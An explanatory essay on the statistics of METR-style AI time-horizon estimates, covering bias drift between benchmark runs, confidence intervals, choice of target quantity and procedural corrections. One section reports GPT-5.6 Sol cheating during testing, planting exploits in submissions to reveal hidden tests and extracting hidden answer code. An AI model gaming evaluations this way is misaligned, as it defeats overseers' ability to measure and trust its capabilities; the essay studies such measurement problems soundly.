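# Updating AI capability estimates when the bias of successive benchmark runs changes

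## Benchmark runs, bias and confidence intervals

A benchmark for AI models is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Evaluators use benchmarks to estimate what a model can do, and they repeat the measurement as developers release new models. The procedure usually changes between runs. Evaluators add tasks, drop faulty ones, swap the software through which a model acts, tighten the scoring and correct mistakes in their analysis code. Any of these changes can change a score even when the model hasn't changed. Anyone who combines old and new results therefore faces both random error, which comes from the tasks and attempts the evaluator happened to use, and bias, which is a systematic error in one direction. Ordinary confidence intervals account only for the random error.

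A run is one measurement of one or more models in which the task suite (the set of tasks), agent software, scoring rule and analysis are all fixed. One of the best-documented series of runs comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit that has published "time horizons" for leading AI models since March 2025. METR also publishes its analysis code and the outcomes of individual attempts, so outsiders can redo the calculation. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), did so for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

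### From tasks to a published number

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with the current figures, notes that models usually finish such tasks several times faster.

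The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions a person can answer in a second or two, such as which file is most likely to hold a password, to tasks that take up to 30 hours. Many belong to families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. In January 2026, METR introduced an enlarged suite, version 1.1, with 228 tasks in 79 families.

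To assign each task a length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it while being timed, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the ordinary mean of their logarithms, converted back to minutes). Completion times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and the geometric mean keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For tasks with no usable human time, METR relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks in the current suite at 29%. Measured times are scarcest for the hardest tasks. METR (2026), announcing version 1.1, reported them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

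To test a model, METR's staff first use a small separate set of tasks for elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, budget and scaffold meant to bring out the model's best performance. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. They then launch about six independent attempts at every task in the main suite (about eight in the original study), each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. METR's documents call each attempt a "run", which differs from the sense of "run" used above. Software scores each attempt, and reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking, where the model has satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. Every attempt is recorded as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

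The last step turns passes and fails into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable, and h is the published horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the odds of success are h/t, which gives 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task, 1 to 1 (50%) on a two-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so sixteen similar tasks count for as much as four unrelated ones.

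A model with a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks can still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% time horizon was then measured at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on roughly another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of what looks like chance in the curve is therefore variation between tasks, which matters a good deal for the confidence interval.

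### How METR makes its interval

METR's 95% intervals come from a bootstrap, which simulates collecting new data by resampling the existing data. The analysis code draws task families at random with replacement, so some families may appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within the chosen families, and attempts within the chosen tasks, in the same way. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this process 10,000 times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded horizons.

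Starting with families is the right choice, because attempts at the same task carry much the same information. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent given the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be unanimous, all passes or all fails. In the data, 83% are. The public release for version 1.1 holds 24,008 distinct attempts, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), but for the width of an interval, the effective sample size is nearer to the 79 families. At the top of the range, estimates become extremely dependent on a few tasks. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task might change Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

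METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026) on the limitations of the method, explained that the lower end means that 2.5% of task draws would be hard enough to give a figure below 1 hour 49 minutes, if the bootstrap fairly imitates drawing new tasks. He added that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

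So the interval covers the draw of tasks and the luck of individual attempts. What it leaves out follows from the procedure: anything that stays the same in all 10,000 resamples cannot widen the interval. The human times stay the same, and METR, in a research note of March 2026, names noise in those times as an important source of uncertainty outside the current model. The scaffold, the scoring rule and the logistic shape stay the same too. (The shape is not a formality: with a more flexible curve, some of Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's published intervals.)

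Several of these fixed ingredients bias the capability estimate in a known direction. Kwa and colleagues point out that counting only successful human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which understates the models' capability. Their limited elicitation effort also understates it. But the paid professionals lack the background of someone who does such work daily, so their recorded times are probably longer than an expert in the job would need, which overstates the models' capability. These errors may partly cancel, but the bootstrap cannot show whether they do.

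Resampling also assumes that the tasks in the suite were drawn at random from a larger population, but METR wrote and selected its tasks, and Kwa concedes that the population is not well defined. If the selection favours tasks that models do well on, or tasks that they fail, every resample has the same bias.

### Why the unit is the doubling

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extends from 180 minutes below the estimate to 936 minutes above it. The two sides look less lopsided as ratios, with the lower end at the estimate divided by 2.7 and the upper end at the estimate times 4.2. Errors in time horizons are generally multiplicative because the curve is a function of the logarithm of task length and because the times humans take also vary by factors.

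Taking logarithms to base 2 turns factors into sums, so a difference of 1 is a doubling and a difference of −1 is a halving. A figure 25% too high is off by +0.32 doublings and one 20% too low by −0.32, regardless of the length of the horizon. On this scale, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1.4 doublings below the estimate to 2.1 above. Kwa describes intervals of about a factor of 2 each way as typical of earlier models, which is ±1 doubling, or a standard deviation of roughly half a doubling. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so an error of one doubling misplaces a model by about seven months on that trend.

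When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, there is little data to bound its horizon from above, so the interval stays lopsided even on a log scale. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is 12 hours and the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 1.3 doublings down and 2.5 up. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current suite. Doublings are convenient for expressing errors but somewhat less reliable for measuring ability, because they don't all represent the same gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

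### The measurement equation

With everything in doublings, one line describes any reported result:

reported log score = true log capability + bias of the run + sampling error

or, in symbols, y = θ + b + e.

The true log capability, θ, is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon the evaluator wants to know. Nguyen and Fithian define such a horizon without reference to any particular data, as the length at which the model's average success rate on tasks of that length in a population is 50%. Their definition leaves open the population, the human times and the elicitation. Until the evaluator specifies these, θ is undefined, and so is the bias of any run. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, similarly treats its fitted horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the human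 baseline, the task family and the mix of attempts.

Measurement bias, b, is the average result of a run minus θ, where the average is over hypothetical repetitions with new tasks and new attempts but the same procedure. If the human times are all 25% too long, every repetition has that error, which adds about 0.32 to b. In the simplest version, b is the same for all models in a run. If a scaffold suits one model better than another, b differs by model.

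The remaining error is sampling error, e, which comes from which tasks and attempts happened to be drawn. It averages zero over the imaginary repetitions. In an actual run, though, the tasks are drawn once and every model is tested on the same ones, so an easy draw raises all their scores together. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of different models are highly correlated for this reason.

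Bias drift is the change in b from one run to the next. A constant bias does limited harm to comparisons, since it shifts every result equally. Drift is more dangerous because it can be mistaken for a change in the trend. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the difference by extrapolating from the model o1 to forecast when models will reach a horizon of one working month. Halving all the horizons delays the date by about 0.6 years, while a trend half as fast delays it by 4.8 years.

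Coverage is the share of intervals, over many uses of a procedure, that contain the true value. For 95% intervals, it should be about 95%. Evaluators can check coverage by simulation, where they know the truth, and it can fall short even when there is no bias. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, includes a simulation of 16 workers doing 15 tasks each. Nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 87.8% of the time when the bootstrap resampled tasks and 91.0% when it resampled whole workers. A method that leaves out one worker at a time reached 95.0%.

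An interval's coverage also depends on which quantity it is meant to contain. *Reliability inference for semi-Markov models based on multiple trajectories* (2026) gives an example from engineering. An interval for a machine's mean time to failure, computed from histories cut off after 20 steps, can have good coverage for the cut-off mean and still lie far from the full mean. Similarly, METR's intervals may have very good coverage for θ + b, the horizon that this procedure would give on average over fresh tasks, but cover θ itself much less often.

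### An invented example

Suppose a model's true horizon is 128 minutes, so θ is 7. The human times used for the suite are too long, which gives the run a bias of +0.5 doublings. Its estimate will therefore average 7.5, or 181 minutes. With 80 independent task families, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, about what METR's intervals imply for earlier models. The evaluator does not know about the bias and reports the estimate ±1.96 standard deviations.

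Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of families, so quadrupling the number of families halves it. The bias stays at 0.5 because the human times for the new tasks come from the same method as those for the old ones.

| Task families | Standard deviation of sampling error | Half-width of the "95%" interval | Coverage, no bias | Coverage, bias always +0.5 | Coverage, bias varies by run |
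|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| 320 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 95% | 48% | 62% |
| 1,280 | 0.125 | 0.245 | 95% | 2% | 37% |

The fifth column assumes a bias of +0.5 in every run. With 80 families, the interval is wide enough that it still usually contains the true value. With 1,280, it narrows around 181 minutes and almost always misses the true value, even though the estimate's typical total error (the root of the mean squared error) falls from 0.71 doublings to 0.52.

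In the last column, each run's bias is drawn separately from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The results are now right on average over many runs, but coverage still falls short because the interval accounts only for s, the standard deviation of the sampling error. The standard deviation of the results around the truth is √(s² + 0.5²). To get 95% coverage, an evaluator must also estimate the standard deviation of the bias, which can't be done by adding more tasks of the same kind.

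### The same model again, or a newer one

When an evaluator measures the same model in two runs, θ is the same in both and drops out of the difference between the results. That difference is the drift, b₂ − b₁, plus the difference in sampling error, so none of it is progress. For example, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes with its first suite and 320 minutes with version 1.1, a shift of 0.15 doublings that comes entirely from measurement.

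Sampling error should also be smaller in such a comparison than the published intervals suggest. METR points out that those intervals reflect how much results would vary if every task were drawn anew, but the two suites share most of their tasks. The error from the choice of shared tasks affects both results in much the same way, so it largely cancels when they are compared. The second result may therefore reflect a real drift even if it falls well inside the first interval.

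When the second run tests a newer model, the difference between the two results includes a third term, the difference in true capability, which cannot be separated from the drift using the two reported numbers alone. In the March note, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, 1.2 doublings above the 320 minutes reported for its predecessor. But between the two publications METR had corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The measured gain therefore combines progress with a change of procedure, and probably understates the progress. A newer model's result outside the older model's interval would also not be evidence against that interval, which applied only to the older model.

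Comparing two models is much safer when both are measured in the same run. Any bias they share cancels, as does part of the sampling error, because both face the same tasks. Kwa calls the error bars for such comparisons "a bit smaller", and warns against reading anything into gaps of 10% or 20%. The published intervals alone don't capture this reduction in error, because METR's bootstrap resamples separately for each model and so loses the correlation between their errors. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are equally capable. To assess the difference between them, an evaluator has to refit both models on the same resampled tasks and look at the spread of the difference.

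Sometimes even the identity of the model is uncertain. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 by the time Kwa and colleagues wanted to test it, so they measured davinci-002, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted it at GPT-3's release date. If the two models differ in capability, that difference enters the series under a single model's name and would look exactly like drift in later comparisons.

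## Choosing the quantity to be estimated

The same run can be unbiased for one choice of θ and badly biased for another. Suppose a run's estimate of a model's horizon is two hours on average. If θ is the horizon on the run's tasks with the run's prompts and tools, the estimate is unbiased. If θ is the model's best performance on those tasks, and better prompts and tools would raise its horizon to four hours, the estimate is one doubling too low. If θ is the horizon on a software company's everyday work, where the model would reach only 30 minutes, the estimate is two doublings too high.

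### Four possible targets

The narrowest target is suite performance, the model's average result on exactly these tasks with exactly this scaffold. It suits a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model beats the last one, or an outsider who wants to reproduce a result. All the tasks of interest are already in the suite, so the only sampling error is random variation between attempts. METR also resamples tasks when computing its intervals, which makes them too wide for this purpose. Bias comes only from mistakes in carrying out the procedure, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers. Memorised solutions don't bias the estimate, because a model that has memorised them does perform well on the suite.

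Population performance is how well the model would do, with the same scaffold, on all tasks of the kind that the suite samples. Claims about trends need this target, since few people care about METR's 228 tasks for their own sake. With this target, task selection and memorisation both become sources of bias. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR about the method's limitations, explains that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. Nathan Witkin, a critic of the benchmark, checked 35 of the 46 task families that METR's original suite took from its largest source, and found that eleven had public solutions (Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). A model that has seen those solutions will do better on the suite than on the population.

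The most important quantity for safety decisions is the best performance that good elicitation could reach on the same population. A user with more time than the evaluator may later find a better scaffold, and a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has to allow for that. The downward bias from weak elicitation shrinks as evaluators' tools improve, so evaluators should expect some drift. Its size is hard to establish because they observe only the best performance so far.

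Forecasts of automation need estimates of real-work performance, meaning success on tasks people want done, in the setting where they do them. Many features that make a benchmark practical, such as automatic scoring and self-contained tasks, can bias those estimates. Success can also mean helping a person work faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up measures the performance of a person and a model together. Kwa points out that converting a time horizon into a speed-up requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking.

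The same change of procedure can be drift under one target and a change of target under another:

| Change between runs | Suite performance | Population performance | Best performance | Real-work performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator fixes an error in the analysis code | Drift | Drift | Drift | Drift |
| New scaffold gets more out of the model | New target | New target | Drift | Drift |
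| Evaluator swaps some tasks for others drawn in the same way | New target | Sampling error | Sampling error | Sampling error |
| Newer models have memorised some solutions | Real change in θ | Drift | Drift | Drift |
| Evaluator adds tasks from outside the stated population | New target | Drift | Drift | Drift, perhaps towards the truth |

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on version 1.1 of its suite in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies to improve the score. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

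METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Doublings above the standard figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 0 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.7 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 4.6 |

The 71-hour estimate lies above the interval for the standard rule, and the 11.3-hour estimate lies below the interval for discarding. The interval for discarding spans almost ten doublings because discarding removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

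It would be tempting to average the three. The geometric mean is about 60 hours and the ordinary mean about 117, taking 270 at face value. But each rule estimates a different probability. For a given task, let s be the share of attempts that succeed honestly, f the share that fail honestly, and c the share in which the model cheats. Then the success rate is:

- s if cheating counts as failure
- s / (s + f) if the evaluator discards cheating attempts
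- s + c if cheating counts as success

With s = 0.2, f = 0.3 and c = 0.5, these rates are 20%, 40% and 70%. More attempts would make each figure more precise but would not reduce the differences between them. Their average, 43%, isn't the probability of any outcome someone has asked about.

The choice is much easier once the evaluator fixes a target. Someone who wants finished work within the rules should use s, and 11.3 hours is the relevant estimate, provided that METR's reviewers caught the cheating. Someone who wants to know how well the model could do if it worked honestly needs s + qc, where q is the share of cheating attempts that would have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that q is 0, and counting it as success assumes that q is 1. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that q equals the success rate of the honest attempts. The three results are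 then estimates of one quantity under different assumptions, so a weighted average over values of q makes sense. Collecting evidence on q would be better still. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a new run with different wording might supply some.

A security researcher might instead want to measure the model's skill at exploiting flaws. Counting cheating as success would suit that purpose better, but 270 hours would still be the wrong number, because it is based on how long people take to solve the tasks, not how long they take to break the scoring.

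METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement seems right to me, but it rests on evidence from outside the run.

Comparisons with other models need similar care. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, published by Transformer, put the 11.3-hour figure roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6. But if the target is honest ability, the standard rule penalises a model more the more it cheats, so the same rule biases the two models' estimates by different amounts.

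### The dispute over real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete internal research tasks. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models.

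In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared OpenAI's data and a similar chart from Google with what benchmarks would predict. He estimated the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. The benchmark-derived horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, or 5.0 and 5.4 doublings longer.

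Both sides of that comparison are approximate. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. He derived the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling. These approximations are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the adjustment to OpenAI's figure makes the gap smaller, and the index would have to be off by about 25 points to account for five doublings.

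There are also good reasons to expect a gap. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them. METR's work supports him. Witkin notes that METR's researchers rated their tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work hard, and that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. METR's November 2026 capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to reliability (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*).

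METR's best reply is that it never offered the time horizon as a measure of how much work people can delegate to AI. Kwa writes that a 50% horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours, since some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. He also stresses that METR's tasks are well defined and need little background knowledge, and that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

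Much of the gap may also come from differences in the human completion times. Naam acknowledges estimates that an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times set METR's task lengths. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the speed of its own researchers, a factor of ten would account for 3.3 of the five doublings. Internal horizons would then be shorter by a factor of three or four, rather than about 32.

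Naam's other claim is that the gap is growing, and here the choice of success rate matters a great deal. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1.4 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

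The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the four months usually quoted for recent benchmark trends, while the 80% horizon barely moves. This calculation is rough because two points determine each curve exactly, and the 80% horizons lie far below the two-hour tasks that supply the data. Still, Naam's evidence of slow growth concerns the 80% horizon, so it doesn't show that the 50% horizon has grown slowly too.

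OpenAI's rates also have a changing bias. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), the company cautioned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The rates cover only the tasks that researchers give to agents. These are closer to real work than benchmark tasks are, but they aren't a random sample of the company's research.

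So Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of task that a company can hand over to an AI, at least at 80% reliability. METR's figures can still be accurate for self-contained software tasks, but an evaluator who wants to use them for real work has to add a bias term of several doublings, with its own wide uncertainty.

### Correction or new target?

Even for the same model, θ cancels between two runs only if both have the same target. Otherwise, the difference is:

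y₂ − y₁ = (θ₂ − θ₁) + (b₂ − b₁) + (e₂ − e₁)

Scores alone cannot separate a change in θ from a change in b, so the evaluator has to use the definition of the quantity being estimated to decide which one changed. A revision is a correction if the old run gave a wrong answer to the question as originally stated and the new procedure reduces that error, but it creates a new target if the old answer was right and the question has changed.

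METR's (2026) fix to the curve-fitting mistake in March was clearly a correction, because the tasks, the attempts and the question stayed the same. The enlarged suite is harder to classify. METR removed or modified tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could easily game them. Those changes are corrections under any of the four targets. But METR also added 73 tasks, which it thinks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It accepted this "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in return for a better suite.

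METR's description is correct by definition for suite performance, but for population performance, whether it is correct depends on which population the original suite was meant to represent. The new tasks corrected a lopsided selection if they had always belonged to that population; otherwise, METR moved to a new population. METR had published principles for choosing tasks but no rigid selection criteria, so it is impossible to tell how much of the shift was a correction. METR concluded that the update had highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks. Its results page lists the two versions separately, which is safer when it is unclear whether the population changed.

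A change in how human task times are measured can also create a new target. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to another benchmark, defines task length by the time a median AI researcher would need without AI, whereas METR let people use language models on some of its longest tasks. According to the article, the two sets of horizons therefore aren't directly comparable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account raises METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, or 0.36 to 0.56 doublings. This adjustment is a correction if the target is the time a typical professional needs, but it creates a new target if the original one was the average time of those who succeed.

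OpenAI may have changed what its internal figures measure between its September and November reports. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required human intervention, according to The Rundown AI. The November report describes agents completing tasks "on their own". If success now excludes tasks where a person stepped in, the September and November figures don't belong in a single series.

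After a correction, the new result is evidence about whether the old interval was any good, but after a change of target it isn't, because the old interval was for a different quantity. Whenever a new result falls outside an old interval, evaluators can therefore excuse the miss by saying that the target has changed. The best protection against this is to write the target down before the results come in.

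### A specification to reuse

This version is for population performance on software tasks. An evaluator with another target would change the details but should fill in every line.

- Quantity: the task length at which the named model succeeds in 50% of attempts, averaged over tasks of that length in the population. Report it in hours and as a base-2 logarithm.
- Population: self-contained software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take one person between one minute and 40 hours and have no public solution. State how much weight each family of similar tasks receives.
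- Human time: the typical time for a professional with five years' experience who is new to the task and works without AI. Treat a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it.
- Success: the submission does what the instructions ask, by means that they allow. Count cheating as failure, and also publish the share of cheating attempts and the result of counting them as successes.
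- Elicitation: one named version of the scaffold, with a fixed budget for each attempt and prompts chosen on a separate set of tasks.
- Corrections: repairs to scoring, human times, task selection or analysis code that bring the procedure closer to the lines above. Recalculate earlier results where the data allow it, and otherwise treat the shift as bias drift.
- New target: any change to the quantity, population, human time, success rule or elicitation as defined above. Give the new series its own version number, and don't join it to the old one without estimating a conversion.

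## Measuring how much each change of procedure moves the score

An evaluator can measure the drift caused by a change of procedure by applying the old and new procedures to the same model, ideally on the same tasks. The evaluator can recalculate the result from stored attempts, at almost no cost, if the change only removes tasks or alters the analysis code, the human times or the pass mark. A new scaffold, a bigger budget or reworded tasks require new attempts, which are expensive for long tasks.

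Most published figures for how much a change of procedure moves a time horizon come from the March 2026 research note, in which METR recalculated its results under many different assumptions. The effects were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time and therefore the fewest tasks hard enough to estimate that horizon precisely.

### Analysis code

Until METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake on 3 March 2026, the code chose the values of h and β that maximised

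10 × L − β²

where L is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the curve makes the data. The second term is a penalty on steep curves, a technique known as regularization, and it made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. METR's fix was to replace the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

The mistake made strong models' horizons too long and weak models' horizons too short. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so most of the data lie to the left of the point where its curve crosses 50%, and a shallower curve through those data reaches 50% further to the right. For a weak model, most of the data lie on the other side, so the shallower curve crosses 50% too far to the left. Because the newest models' horizons were overestimated and the oldest models' underestimated, progress looked faster than it was. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by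 up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings.

The logistic shape causes a similar problem. The curve implies that a strong model almost never fails very short tasks, but models occasionally do. Because these failures are so improbable under a steep curve, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this change only improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

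METR tried eleven alternative ways of fitting the success curve. One caps the chance of success at 99.5% on even the easiest task, others use curves that approach 100% more slowly, and several smooth the observed success rates without assuming a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare their accuracy, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining data and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. METR's figures imply that this curve puts Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, about half a doubling below the official estimate, which is fairly good evidence that the official estimate is too high.

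The 80% horizon also depends on how the analysis treats tasks of equal length but unequal difficulty. Suppose a model's odds of success on a task of average difficulty are four hours divided by the task's length. Its 50% horizon is then four hours, and its 80% horizon appears to be one hour, where the odds are 4 to 1. But suppose half of all tasks are as hard for the model as average tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as average tasks a quarter as long. The model then succeeds on 50% of attempts at the hard one-hour tasks and 94% at the easy ones, for an average of 72%. Its average reaches 80% at about 35 minutes. Ignoring the differences in difficulty inflates the 80% horizon by 0.8 doublings in this example, but doesn't affect the 50% horizon, because the hard and easy tasks balance there.

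This criticism applies less to METR's published figures, because METR fits one curve to all the attempts, so variation in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and lowers the 80% horizon. The inflation appears when an analyst estimates a separate difficulty for each task and then reads the 80% horizon for a task of average difficulty. METR lists separate difficulties among the reasonable refinements it was unable to include in the March note. An evaluator who adopts them should average over the difficulties before reporting an 80% horizon, or the new analysis will raise every model's figure.

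### Errors in human task times

Human task times are very noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors bias the measured horizons instead of averaging out. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times have times that are too long by chance, so a model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it has completed. This makes the 50% horizons of the strongest models too high. The 80% horizon tends to be too low, because when a long task is recorded as short, a model's failures on it are counted at a length where the model would otherwise succeed reliably.

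METR first tried a crude check. It lowered every task time above eight hours to exactly eight hours, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It then used a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), which measures the effect of adding noise and works backwards to estimate the effect of removing it:

1. Estimate the noise already in the data. METR compared different people's times for the same task, and experts' estimates with measured times. The standard deviation was about 1.1 doublings for one person's time and 1.5 for an expert's estimate. Averaging the logarithms of n people's times divides the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by n.
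2. Add more noise. Multiply each task's length by a random factor whose logarithm has a variance of λ times the existing noise variance. The total noise variance is now 1 + λ times the original. METR created 200 such datasets for each value of λ and fitted the success curve to each one.
3. Fit a trend to the results. METR assumed that the horizon with added noise, divided by the reported horizon, equals exp(kλ), and estimated k.
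4. Extend the trend to λ = −1, where the total noise variance is zero. The corrected horizon is the reported horizon times exp(−k).

For Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. That implies a k of about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would lengthen the horizon by about 57%.

The fourth step is the weak one because all the simulations have more noise than the real data, and the trend may not continue as noise decreases. Even among the simulations with λ = 1, the 95% range ran from no effect to a 150% increase. Overall, METR guesses a reduction of about 30% for the strongest models but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

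Corrections for different problems can overlap. The common-slope curve lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by about 30%, and the noise correction lowers the standard estimate by 36%. If the two effects were independent, applying both would give about 5 hours 20 minutes. When METR applied the noise correction to the common-slope curve, the result was 7 hours 51 minutes, only 6% below that curve's uncorrected figure. Noise in the task times distorts a slope estimated for each model separately much more than one estimated from all the models together, so multiplying the two separate corrections would remove much of the same bias twice.

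### Task selection, exposure and faults

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer might have trained on them, even though the public versions include a request not to. METR recalculated the horizons without these tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by at most 5% to 10% in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a drop of 0.74 doublings.

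The drop of 0.74 doublings from removing the public tasks comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. These tasks reward repeated optimisation, which Opus 4.6 also does well on other tests. This seems a better explanation than memorisation, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Removing the public tasks therefore removed a type of work the model is good at, as well as any effect of exposure, and the size of the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter at the top of the range.

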